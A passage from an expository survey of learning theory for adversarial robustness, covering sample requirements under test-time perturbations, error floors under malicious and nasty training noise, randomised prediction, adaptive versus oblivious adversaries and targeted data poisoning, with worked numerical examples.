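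A single example (x, y) can be enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner takes w = yx as its weights and predicts the sign of the score wᵀx′ for a new input x′. Each weight is mostly noise, but the score adds up d weak signals, so its signal is about d while its noise has a standard deviation of about σ²√d. At σ = d^(1/4)/2, the signal is about four times the noise.

An adversary who moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, this is about 0.8εσd, which can easily exceed the signal. Averaging yx over n examples leaves the signal at d and divides the noise in each weight by √n, so the adversary's effect falls to about 0.8εσd/√n. The signal is larger than this once n exceeds roughly 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples needed grows as ε²√d.

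The table works this out for ε = 0.25, σ = d^(1/4)/2 and a θ* whose coordinates are all +1 or −1:

| Features d | Clean error, one example | Error under attack, one example | Examples for 1% error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.004% | about 50% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% | almost 100% | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.003% | almost 100% | 117 |

L* is below 10⁻⁵⁰ in every row, so practically all of the error under attack is excess.

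Schmidt and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the number of training examples needed. When σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, with high probability the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches 64ε²√d. At smaller ε, one example is enough. If θ* follows a standard normal distribution and n is at most ε²σ²/(8 log d), every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is practically guessing. For σ proportional to d^(1/4), the two bounds differ only by constants and a factor of log d.

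The impossibility proof compares the ℓ∞ radius ε with the coordinates of the learner's best estimate of θ*. Given the sample, this estimate is μ′ = z̄·n/(n + σ²), where z̄ is the average of the yᵢxᵢ. Also given the sample, a new positive input is normally distributed around μ′ and a new negative one around −μ′, with the same spread. If no coordinate of μ′ is larger than ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract μ′ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution around zero, so no classifier can distinguish them. The log d appears because the largest of d normal coordinates is about √(2 log d) times the typical one. The adversary needs only the training sample for this attack, so the same two perturbations defeat every classifier trained on that sample.

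The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, but its bound is too small to be informative at the size of real images. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 features and σ = d^(1/4), the bound ε²σ²/(8 log d) is below one example for any ε up to 1. The theorem also averages over all possible θ*, and Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm with good prior information about θ* could need less data.

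### A nonlinear classifier that avoids the cost

In the same paper's second model, the Bernoulli model, every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern yθ* with probability 1/2 + τ. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.124, each feature agrees 62.4% of the time, and one training example is again enough, with high probability, to learn a linear classifier with a clean error of at most 1%.

Once ε exceeds 3τ, or 0.372 in this example, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, regardless of how much data it was trained on. When ε is of the same order as τ, a linear learner needs at least on the order of √d examples for robustness, up to a log factor. Both lower bounds apply only to linear classifiers.

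A nonlinear classifier can replace each feature by its sign before applying the linear rule. An adversary with ε = 0.9 can pull a feature from +1 down to 0.1, and taking the sign restores it to +1. This undoes every attack with ε below 1, so the classifier learned from one example keeps its error of at most 1%. The Gaussian and Bernoulli models are about equally easy to learn without an adversary, but robustness requires about √d times as many examples in the Gaussian model, whatever the learning method, and no extra examples in the Bernoulli model.

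Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a fixed thresholding layer at the front of a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to reach a given robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many values, thresholding made no significant difference.

### Why the learner may have to leave its class

Other work uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, which fixes a class H of two-way classifiers, such as all linear rules, and requires a guarantee that holds for every distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's robust risk must be within γ of the best robust risk in H. More data doesn't reduce the separate gap between that best risk and L* either.

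A learner is proper if it always outputs a member of H, and improper if it may output something else. The distinction matters little in ordinary learning, because picking the member of H with the fewest training errors works whenever the VC dimension v is finite. The corresponding method for robust learning picks the member with the lowest robust training loss, which is an idealised form of adversarial training. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this and every other proper method can fail even when v = 1.

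Their counterexample starts with 3m inputs whose ε-neighbourhoods don't overlap, all with the true label +1. For every choice of m of these inputs, the class H contains one rule that predicts −1 at a single point in the ε-neighbourhood of each chosen input and +1 everywhere else. No two rules share a −1 point. H has a VC dimension of at most 1 because no rule labels two −1 points from different rules both −1, and two −1 points from the same rule always get equal labels.

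Now suppose the data come from only 2m of the inputs, the ones where some rule has no blind spot. That rule has zero robust risk. A proper learner with m examples has seen at most m different inputs, and it must output a rule with m blind spots. It can keep them away from the inputs it has seen, but at least half of the unseen inputs can still occur, and the examples don't reveal which. On average, at least m/2 of its blind spots fall on inputs that can occur, so its expected robust risk is at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues combined such families for every m into a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

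A learner can avoid this problem by outputting a predictor outside H. No two of these rules predict −1 at the same point, so the majority vote of any three predicts +1 everywhere, which no rule in H does.

### The number of examples that suffices

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever perturbations the adversary may use. When some member of H has zero robust risk, on the order of v·v*/γ examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension v* is the VC dimension after points and classifiers swap roles. It can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, so at v = 10 the product v·v* can reach 20,470.

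Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. For example, if the adversary can move any input anywhere, only the two constant predictions can be robust, and if a perfect robust rule exists, one training example shows which to use. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) found a different dimension that determines exactly which classes are robustly learnable, and showed that their 2019 learner was not optimal.

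Two papers from 2026 removed the factor v*. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains many classifiers by minimising robust loss on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, used a similar vote over random subsets that keep each example with probability 1/2. Their sufficient numbers of examples are, up to a constant,

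- (v + log(1/δ))/γ if some member of H has zero robust risk;
- (v + log(1/δ))/γ² in general.

Ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary can't perturb anything, and it already requires this many examples in the worst case. The bounds are therefore optimal for guarantees that hold for every distribution and every kind of perturbation.

A vote works where a single classifier fails, because the adversary must find one point at which at least half of the voters are wrong. Hanneke and Shaeiri use this in a short counting argument for the case where a perfect robust rule exists. They leave out one example at a time and let q be the number of left-out examples on which the vote fails, each at some harmful point nearby. A classifier trained on an example is right at that example's harmful point, so if a classifier is wrong at one of these q points, its training subset left out the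 corresponding example. There are exponentially many ways to leave out examples, but a class of VC dimension v can produce only about q^v different error patterns. These counts are compatible only if q is at most 60v, so the expected robust risk after n examples is at most 60v/(n + 1). For v = 10, about 60,000 examples guarantee an expected robust risk of at most 1%.

The vote can take a lot of computation. Montasser proves that, for some classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1, a learner that can access H only through a robust-loss minimiser must call it at least v* times. With fewer calls, its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. Ordinary learning needs only three such calls. For linear rules, v* is about as small as v, so this problem doesn't arise.

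These bounds are consistent with the √d sample requirement in the Gaussian model. Linear rules through the origin have v = d, so the PAC guarantee requires at least on the order of d examples with or without an adversary. The Gaussian problem is far easier than the worst case, so ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d, still well below d.

### Rates when only smoothness is known

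Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, fix neither a distribution nor a class. Write p(x) for the probability that an input x has label 1. The best ordinary classifier predicts 1 wherever p(x) is at least 1/2. The main assumptions are:

- **Smoothness β.** For β up to 1, moving a distance t along a feature changes p by at most a constant times t^β. Larger values of β also restrict its derivatives.
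- **Margin a.** The probability that p(X) is within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^a, so a larger a means fewer ambiguous inputs.
- **Density.** The inputs fill the cube [0,1]^d, with a density bounded above and away from zero.

The adversary moves inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. With the same smoothness in every direction, and under some limits on a and β, the best achievable excess in the worst case is of order

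n^(−β(1+a)/(2β+d)) + ψ(ε).

When aβ < 1, the attack term ψ(ε) is ε^(β(1+a)/(β+1)). Otherwise it is proportional to ε, with an extra log factor if aβ = 1 and β > 1. One classifier attains the rate, and provably none can improve on it by more than a constant factor. If smoothness varies by direction, the harmonic mean of the β values sets the sample term, but the least smooth direction alone sets the attack term.

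Here the excess is measured from the lowest ordinary risk, not from L*. Zhang and colleagues show that the attack term remains even when the learner knows the distribution, so ψ(ε) is the worst-case gap between L* and the lowest ordinary risk. Once this term dominates, more data can't improve the rate. The formula then gives little information about how fast the excess over L* falls, because constant factors in the attack term can obscure that decrease.

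The attack term comes from the shape of the decision boundary. An input is susceptible if the classifier predicts both labels somewhere within ε of it, because the adversary can then always cause an error. For any classifier, the excess under attack is at most the sum of its ordinary excess and the probability that an input is susceptible, and at least half that sum.

Suppose p crosses to the other side of 1/2 on a narrow strip of width h. Ignoring the strip adds about h^(β+1) to a classifier's ordinary error, while following it adds about ε in error from the susceptible inputs along its edges. Ignoring the strip therefore gives the lower total error when h is below about ε^(1/(β+1)). Dobriban and colleagues' optimal three-class rule dropped its middle region for the same reason. Many such strips can fit into one distribution when aβ < 1, and together they produce the fractional power of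 ε.

Test-time robustness also conflicts with clean accuracy. With one feature, β = 1, a = 1/2 and ε = 1/√n, the best rate under attack is n^(−3/8), but a classifier that achieves the best rate on clean data can do no better than n^(−1/3) under attack. With a million examples, these rates are about 0.0056 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

### What carries over to neural networks

The experiments of Schmidt and colleagues are consistent with the idea that robustness needs more data. A wide network trained on CIFAR-10 classified attacked training images almost perfectly, but its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, compared with about 87% on clean ones. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number images, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. These results come from particular training methods, and other methods might need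 less data.

The theorems give no useful number for such networks. A network that can fit any labelling of its n training images has a VC dimension of at least n, so a bound of order v/n gives no useful guarantee. Under the smoothness rates, with β = 1, a = 1 and 3,072 features, halving the sample term would take 2^1537 times as many examples. Since networks do learn from 50,000 images, real images must have structure that these assumptions leave out, and they don't fill the cube. Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with adversarially trained networks, but on small problems. On 569 breast cancer cases with three features, their method's average error over a range of radii was 6.4%, against 6.8% and 7.0% for two such networks.

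The failure of proper learning may explain robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training lowers the robust loss on the training set but raises it on new data. Nobody has shown that real networks have blind spots arranged as in the counterexample. If they do, a vote among networks trained on different subsets should help, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave that as an open question. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the networks Dai and colleagues tested also fell far short of L* on their own training images.

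## The error that corrupted training data force on a classifier

With clean training data, a classifier's excess error over L* shrinks as the sample grows. If an adversary controls a fixed fraction of the examples, some error on clean test inputs can remain however large the sample is. To isolate the effect of corruption, the theory assumes that some rule in a known class H labels every clean input correctly. Enough uncorrupted data would then bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

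### The floor under malicious noise

In the malicious noise model, examples arrive one at a time. With probability η, the adversary supplies the example and may choose any input and any label. Otherwise, the example is a clean draw with its true label. Because chance determines which examples the adversary supplies, it can't choose which clean examples to remove.

Suppose H contains two rules that agree on every input except one, x*, which has probability p. The first rule labels x* +1 and the second labels it −1. If the first rule is true, clean copies of x* labelled +1 make up a share (1 − η)p of the data. The adversary fills all its places with copies of x* labelled −1, which make up a share η. The two labels are equally frequent when

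(1 − η)p = η, or p = η/(1 − η).

If the second rule is true, the adversary inserts copies labelled +1, and the data have the same distribution as before. No sample, however large, can distinguish the two rules. A classifier that gives x* a fixed label therefore mislabels it under one of the rules, with an error of η/(1 − η).

At η = 10%, this floor is 11.1%. Of 1,000 training examples, about 100 are the adversary's copies of x* with the wrong label, and the 900 clean examples include about 100 copies with the correct label. The learner can't determine which label is correct, even with a million examples, because x* then appears about 100,000 times with each label. Held-out data from the same source don't help either, because both rules disagree with 10% of them, although on clean inputs one rule has no error and the other has 11.1%.

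Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved this impossibility result in a slightly different setting, where positive and negative examples come from separate sources. A learner can reach a target error t only if the noise rate is below t/(1 + t), which is the same condition solved for η. A target of 10% requires less than 9.1% noise. The result holds for any running time and sample size, and requires only that H contain two rules whose pairs of labels on four points cover all four possible combinations. Kearns and Li add that their results extend to randomized rules, but their proof of this one doesn't, because flipping a fair coin on the disputed points would halve the error.

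### The floor under nasty noise

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced the nasty adversary, who inspects the whole sample before choosing what to replace. In their version, the number of changes follows a binomial distribution with mean ηn, as it does under malicious noise. The nasty adversary is more powerful because it also chooses which examples to remove.

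Now let x* have probability 2η. Whichever rule is true, the adversary flips a fair coin for each copy of x* in the sample and reverses the label on heads. It therefore changes each example with probability 2η × 1/2 = η, which is its budget. The labels at x* are now fair coin tosses under both rules. A classifier that gives x* a fixed label is wrong there under one of the rules, with an error of 2η, or 20% at η = 10%.

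Nasty noise roughly doubles the error floor because each change removes a true label and adds a false one. In a sample of 1,000, the malicious adversary needs 100 false copies of an example to balance 100 true ones. With the same number of changes, the nasty adversary can balance 200 true copies by converting half of them to false ones.

Bshouty and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reach an error below 2η for any non-trivial class. Like the malicious floor, this one holds for the worst-case distribution and true rule. If x* had probability 30%, an adversary with η = 10% could corrupt only a third of its labels, and the true label would keep a two-to-one majority. A less frequent x* would add less to the learner's error. In the earlier Gaussian example, replacing 5% of each class raised the median rule's error by only 0.2 percentage points. The floors apply to error averaged over all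 inputs, so an adversary who knows the test input in advance may do much more damage to that one prediction.

### Why the most consistent rule reaches the floor

A learner with unlimited computing time can search H for the rule that agrees with the most training examples. A short counting argument shows that this is enough.

Under nasty noise with ηn changes, the true rule disagrees with at most ηn examples in the altered sample, so the selected rule does too. Restoring the original sample changes ηn examples, so the selected rule makes at most 2ηn errors on the clean sample. If H has finite VC dimension v, a sample of order v/γ² is enough for every rule in H to have an error rate on the clean sample within γ of its true error. The selected rule then has a true error of at most 2η + γ.

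Under malicious noise, the selected rule again disagrees with at most ηn examples. Even if all of those are clean, they make up at most a fraction η/(1 − η) of the clean examples, so the error is at most η/(1 − η) + γ. These guarantees match the two impossibility results except for γ. More data reduces γ but doesn't change the lower bounds those results set.

The early sufficient conditions were weaker. Kearns and Li showed that, for a finite class and a noise rate below t/4, any rule that agrees with a fraction 1 − t/2 of a large enough sample has an error below t. For example, there are 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions of 100 yes-or-no features, such as "feature 3 is on and feature 8 is off". For a target error of 20% and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 13,600 examples of each class and less than 5% noise. The impossibility result rules out learning only at noise rates of 16.7% or more. The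 theorem doesn't cover the rates in between, but the counting argument shows that learning is possible there.

A learner needs many more examples as the malicious noise rate approaches the limit of t/(1 + t), where t is the target error. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999) proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* that the number needed is on the order of t/Δ² + v/Δ, up to logarithmic factors, where v is the VC dimension and Δ is how far the noise rate is below the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with t = 20% and v = 10, a learner needs about 3,000 examples when the noise rate is one percentage point below the limit and 210,000 when it is a tenth of a point below.

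### What randomised prediction saves

If the two labels at x* are equally frequent, a classifier can choose between them at random with equal probability. It is then wrong half the time at x* under either rule, so the two-rule construction forces an error of only 5.6% under malicious noise and 10% under nasty noise. It is harder to determine whether a learner can always do this well, because it isn't given the locations of the disputed inputs.

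Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that no learner can beat ½·η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, and that a learner can approach this value with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to v, their method reached only 6/7 of the deterministic floor. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, closed the gap and found the optimal values for nasty noise as well:

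| Corruption | Floor for fixed labels | Floor with randomised prediction | The two at η = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | ½·η/(1 − η) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Nasty, unknown distribution | 2η | 1.5η | 20% and 15% |
| Nasty, known distribution | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |
| Nasty, labels only | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |

No algorithm can guarantee an error below the value in the third column, but for any class of finite VC dimension v, an algorithm can come arbitrarily close to it. For malicious noise, the algorithm needs on the order of v/γ² examples to come within γ of that value.

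That algorithm keeps a set of weighted rules from H. To label an input, it usually draws seven rules at random according to their weights and takes a majority vote. With probability 3/19 it uses a single drawn rule instead. During training it repeatedly finds the rule in H that, if true, would make the current predictor perform worst, and gives that rule more weight. Voting makes the predictions more decisive than the weights alone would, so if 60% of the weight favours +1, the algorithm predicts +1 with probability 69%.

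Drawing one rule would give 60%, which is too low. Blanc proves that no random mixture of rules from H can achieve any of the optimal errors in general, even with v = 1 and unlimited data. The best learner therefore has to use predictors outside H, as in learning with test-time perturbations. Choosing the best learner also requires knowing the kind of noise, because no single algorithm is optimal for both malicious noise and label-only corruption.

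The value of 1.5η for nasty noise comes from an attack that hides a high-probability input. In an example with η = 10%, the clean distribution gives points A and B a probability of 10% each and spreads the other 80% thinly over many points, each with a consistent label. The adversary replaces the true copies of B with a few wrongly labeled copies of B and many false copies of A, so that A makes up 20% of the training examples and its labels are evenly split. The learner then errs on 5% of the clean distribution by guessing at random at A and on 10% by believing the label at B, for a total of 15%, or 1.5η. It can't tell that it should also guess at random at B, because B looks like the other rare points in the training data. The general lower bound is 1.5η minus a term of order 1/v, where v is the VC dimension, so it approaches 1.5η only for classes with a large VC dimension.

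A learner that knows the distribution of inputs would notice that B is almost missing from the training data. It could then reduce the error to 10% by flipping a coin at both points. Blanc's algorithm judges each candidate rule by how many changes the adversary would have needed if that rule were true, counting both wrong labels and any unexplained shift in the inputs. A trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs can replace full knowledge of the distribution, so such a sample can lower the error that corruption forces. Blanc leaves open whether an efficient version of the algorithm exists.

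The error floors are higher for fixed labels than for randomised ones only when some individual inputs have substantial probability. Otherwise, a learner can flip a coin once for each possible input and keep the result as a fixed label. It is then right about half the time on a disputed region, nearly as good as flipping a new coin for each prediction. Exact copies of photographs rarely recur in nature, so the lower, randomised floors seem more relevant for images.

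### Why random label noise has no such floor

In random label noise, each training label is independently replaced by a wrong one with probability η. With two classes, a rule whose true error is e disagrees with an expected share

η + (1 − 2η)e

of the noisy labels. For η below 1/2 the true rule has the lowest expected disagreement. At η = 10%, it disagrees with 10% of the labels and a rule with 5% true error disagrees with 14%. A large enough sample shows the difference. Under the malicious and nasty attacks, both rules disagreed with the same 10%.

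*Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proves that choosing the rule that agrees with the most training labels suffices for learning, as long as the average fraction of labels flipped by noise, η, is less than half. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², so 40% noise requires about 16 times as many as 10% noise. At 50% noise, every label is a fair coin toss and no amount of computation can help (Kearns and Vazirani, 1994, *Learning in the Presence of Noise*). These guarantees cover only clean test inputs, and a classifier that has fitted the wrong labels may still be easier to attack at test time.

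With K classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong labels, each wrong label has probability η/(K − 1). The true label stays the most frequent as long as

1 − η > η/(K − 1), or η < (K − 1)/K.

For ten classes, the threshold is 90% if the wrong labels are spread evenly. At η = 80%, an image of a cat still has the label "cat" 20% of the time and each other label only 8.9% of the time. A rule with true error e then disagrees with a fraction 0.8 + 0.11e of the labels on average, so the true rule still disagrees with the fewest, though the difference is reliably detectable only in a large sample. If all wrong labels for cats are "dog", the threshold falls back to 50%.

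An adversary who chooses the errors can exploit this. Suppose the adversary can change half the labels in a ten-class problem and relabels half the examples of each class as the next class, so half the zeros become ones and half the nines become zeros. If H also contains the rule that gives every input the next label, the data fit that rule as well as the true one. Any classifier that assigns each input a fixed label is wrong on at least half of all inputs under one of the two rules. Random noise at the same rate would leave 50% of each class with the true label and 5.6% with each wrong label.

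Spreading the false labels evenly is a poor strategy even at low corruption rates. To make all ten labels equally frequent at x*, a malicious adversary with η = 10% has to add nine false copies for each true one. It can do this only if x* has a probability of 1.2% or less, so predicting a fixed label there adds at most 1.2% to the learner's error. The adversary can force an error of 11.1% by using only one wrong label.

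The fixed-label floors hold for any K of two or more, since the constructions use two rules and two labels. The counting argument for the most consistent rule doesn't depend on K either. Its last step, from the sample to the distribution, works directly for a finite class of rules, but an infinite class needs a multi-class counterpart of the VC dimension. Blanc's impossibility results apply to every K-class problem that contains one of the hard two-class problems. But the matching algorithms rely on majority votes between +1 and −1, and Blanc proves their guarantees only for two labels.

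### Learning in a reasonable time

Searching a whole class for the most consistent rule can take far too long, as with the 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the number of features and the inverse of the target error. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes what such algorithms can and can't learn as the central question of the field.

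For some classes, an efficient algorithm can tolerate malicious noise at a rate within a constant factor of the most any algorithm can tolerate. One example is the class of symmetric functions of d bits, which depend only on how many of the bits are 1. Kearns and Li's algorithm counts the positive and negative examples for each possible number of 1s and predicts the more common label. It tolerates noise up to t/8, where t is the target error, while no algorithm can tolerate t/(1 + t). With d = 100 and t = 10%, it tolerates 1.25% noise, while a learner given only positive examples can tolerate at most about 0.1%, even with unlimited computing time.

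Conjunctions are harder to learn from corrupted data. For 100 features and a target error of 10%, Kearns and Li's best efficient method for general conjunctions tolerated a corruption rate of about 0.7%, ignoring constants, while the limit for any algorithm is 9.1%. They came closer to that limit for conjunctions of only a few features. They also proved that approaching it with an efficient algorithm that outputs a conjunction is at least as hard as finding a better approximation algorithm for set cover, a well-known hard problem.

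The 0.7% figure comes from a method that works for any efficiently learnable class. If an ordinary algorithm needs s clean examples, the learner runs it many times, each time on a fresh sample of size s. At a noise rate of (ln s)/s, the probability that a sample contains no false examples is at least about 1/s². After a polynomial number of runs, at least one sample has probably been clean, and the learner keeps the output that agrees best with new data. With s = 1,000, the method tolerates 0.69% noise.

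Random label noise is far less of an obstacle. Efficient algorithms can learn conjunctions at any fixed noise rate below 50%. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, showed more generally that any class a statistical query algorithm can learn is also learnable under random label noise. Such an algorithm uses only estimates of probabilities over the whole distribution, not individual examples. Random label noise distorts those estimates in a predictable way, so the learner can correct for it, but an adversary's changes follow no such pattern.

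### When choosing the examples makes learning harder

With unlimited computation, a learner can reach an error of order η under both malicious and nasty noise, so any larger difference between them must come from limits on computation. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) compared what efficient algorithms can do under each. They found opposite answers for learners that must handle every distribution and learners that must handle only one.

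For learners that must handle every distribution, the two models are essentially equivalent. If an efficient algorithm reaches error e under malicious noise at rate η, another reaches

1.01·(e(1 − η) + η)

under nasty noise at the same rate. At η = 10%, the best fixed-label error of 11.1% becomes 20.2%, and the best randomised error of 5.6% becomes 15.2%. Apart from the factor 1.01, these are exactly the nasty-noise floors. Blanc's lower bound of 1.5η shows that no conversion of this kind can add less error in general.

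The proof splits a nasty attack into deleting a fraction η of the clean data and adding the same amount of false data. A malicious adversary can already add false data, so the original learner handles that part. Deleting examples changes the distribution of inputs, but the original learner works for every distribution, so its error on the trimmed one is at most e. The trimmed distribution makes up 1 − η of the original, and at worst the learner is wrong on all of the deleted part. Its error on the original distribution is therefore at most e(1 − η) + η.

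Raising the learner's chance of success turned out to be harder than expected. The usual method is to split the data into parts, train on several of them and use the last to choose the best result. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that this can fail against a nasty adversary, which can coordinate its changes across all the parts, so they had to find a different method.

When the learner has to handle only one known distribution, the deletion argument breaks down, because the trimmed distribution is no longer one it can handle. The gap can then be arbitrarily large if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. For any ratio r, Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct a class and a rate η such that, with uniformly distributed inputs:

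- an efficient algorithm learns the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η;
- no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

Each function in the class has a secret key. Its labels on one part of the inputs encode a string of bits from which the learner can work out the key, with each bit repeated many times. Its labels on the other inputs look random to anyone without the key. The encoded strings are mostly zeros, so a nasty adversary can turn every 1 into a 0 with few changes, and the learner then sees only zeros, whatever the string was. A malicious adversary can only add contradictory labels alongside the true ones, so the learner can see which bits are unreliable. The code lets the learner narrow the string down to a short list even when many bits are missing, and then test the candidates on the other inputs.

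The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that their output never changes when the same input is added once with each label. If such an algorithm efficiently tolerates 10% malicious noise, an efficient learner exists for any nasty noise rate below 5%. This is because a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one with twice as many false examples, using one to cancel a true example and another to insert what it wants. Blanc, Huang and colleagues prove that the factor of two is necessary, again assuming one-way functions exist. They describe the class behind the large gap as artificial and leave open whether any natural class behaves this way. Both the equivalence and the separation are theorems about two-label problems.

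### What seeing the sample is worth

Under nasty noise, the adversary can delete examples and can see the sample before acting. Seeing the sample matters less than it may seem. The attack behind the 2η floor reverses half the labels at x*, and this plan doesn't depend on the sample, so an oblivious adversary can carry it out just as well. The attack behind 1.5η is oblivious too.

An adversary that sees the sample can still defeat particular algorithms that an oblivious adversary can't. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, give the example of an algorithm that checks whether the number of heads in a set of fair coin tosses is divisible by 100. With 10,000 tosses and η = 1%, an oblivious adversary can bias the coin only slightly, and the check succeeds about 1% of the time. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and change at most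 50 tosses so that the check always succeeds.

Subsampling removes this advantage. The learner collects m examples, lets the adversary corrupt them and runs its algorithm on n of them chosen at random. The adversary doesn't know which ones the algorithm will use. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that this works for every algorithm and every type of corruption with a cost per changed example. The result covers any set of labels, so it holds for K classes. A sufficient sample size is of order

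m = n⁴(ln M)²/γ⁴,

where M is the largest number of values to which the adversary could set one example, counting its original value, and γ is the largest difference that any test of the output could detect.

The bound is polynomial but very large. For an algorithm that uses 1,000 examples, with γ = 0.1 and an adversary who may change only labels among ten classes, it is about 5 × 10¹⁶ examples, ignoring constants. Some increase is necessary, though nobody has shown that it must be this large. Blanc and Valiant consider a uniform distribution over an unknown subset of a million values. The learner must estimate the size of the subset, and the adversary may only delete examples. Against an oblivious adversary, about 1,000 examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, because the learner can estimate the size from repeated values. An adaptive adversary can find and delete the few repeats,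 so the learner then needs about a million examples. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* had already presented a task in which an adaptive adversary raises the requirement from n to about n^(4/3). The equivalence can fail if the set of possible examples is infinite. Blanc and Valiant cite a later result in which finitely many examples suffice against an oblivious adversary but no finite number does against an adaptive one.

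Many algorithms don't need the larger sample. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms behave almost the same against both adversaries without any modification, and they know of no algorithm proven robust to adversarial noise that can't be written in this form. But they cite work by Deng and colleagues in which a method for selecting features with the lasso often picks the wrong ones when an adaptive adversary adds data points, though it succeeds against an oblivious adversary. Blanc, Lange and colleagues' theorem for added data implies that subsampling would make the method succeed against both.

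## Training-data attacks aimed at particular test inputs

Seeing the training sample gives an adversary little extra power over a learner that subsamples, but seeing the test input helps much more because the adversary can then use its whole budget on a single prediction. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who can alter some of a bank's training records and cares about only one decision.

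Targeted poisoning is a game with five moves:

1. The adversary picks a distribution D.
2. Chance draws n training examples and one test pair (x, y) from D.
3. The adversary sees all of them and replaces up to ηn of the training examples with anything at all.
4. The learner trains on the altered sample without knowing x.
5. The model predicts on the original x, and the learner pays for an error.

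The learner's risk is the probability that an adversary can make it mislabel a randomly drawn test input x by making at most ηn changes to the training set. Robust risk has the same form, except that the adversary makes limited changes to x instead of the training set. In both cases, the adversary chooses its changes after x is drawn and can choose different ones for each x.

In untargeted poisoning, the adversary uses one altered training set for all test inputs, so the test input is independent of it. Targeted poisoning lets the altered set depend on the test input x, so a low average error for each altered model does not guarantee that few inputs can be attacked. Each model might be wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, while the adversary can still force an error on 10% of them by preparing a different training set for each input.

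### Two rates

The damage depends on whether some rule in the learner's class H labels every clean input correctly. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if one does, the best achievable error is of order vη, where v is the VC dimension. If none does, the bound is on the excess error, which is the error under attack minus the lowest clean error of any rule in H. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the best achievable excess error is of order √(vη), up to logarithmic factors.

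For v = 10 and η = 0.1%, the rates and the proven bounds are:

| | Error, if H has a perfect rule | Excess error, if it has none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate | vη | √(vη) |
| Value with constants omitted | 1% | 10% |
| Impossibility: no learner can guarantee less than | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Sufficient condition: some learner guarantees at most | 42% | no useful bound |

The values of 1% and 10% illustrate how the damage scales and are not predictions. In the first column, the proven bounds differ by a factor of more than a thousand. In the second, the upper bound is 36√(vη)·ln(e/(vη)), or about 20 here, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1. With v = 10, this bound falls below 50% only when the adversary controls fewer than about one example in ten million. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, and they list closing the gap as an open problem.

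### Why the VC dimension multiplies the damage

The impossibility result for a class with a perfect rule uses v inputs that H can label in every possible way. All but one are rare, with probability η/2 each, and their labels are random. With v = 10, η = 0.1% and 100,000 training examples, each of the nine rare inputs appears about 50 times, and the adversary may change 100 examples. If the test input is one of the nine, the adversary can therefore give all its copies the same label, regardless of the true label. The other inputs give no information about the true label, so the learner is wrong at least half the time. The rare inputs make up 0.45% of the distribution, so the overall error is at least 0.2%.

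At v = 100 there are 99 rare inputs, and the same attack forces an error of about 2.5%. An untargeted adversary would have to spread its 100 changes over nearly 5,000 copies. The lower bound on error under untargeted corruption stays at 2η, or 0.2%, however large v is.

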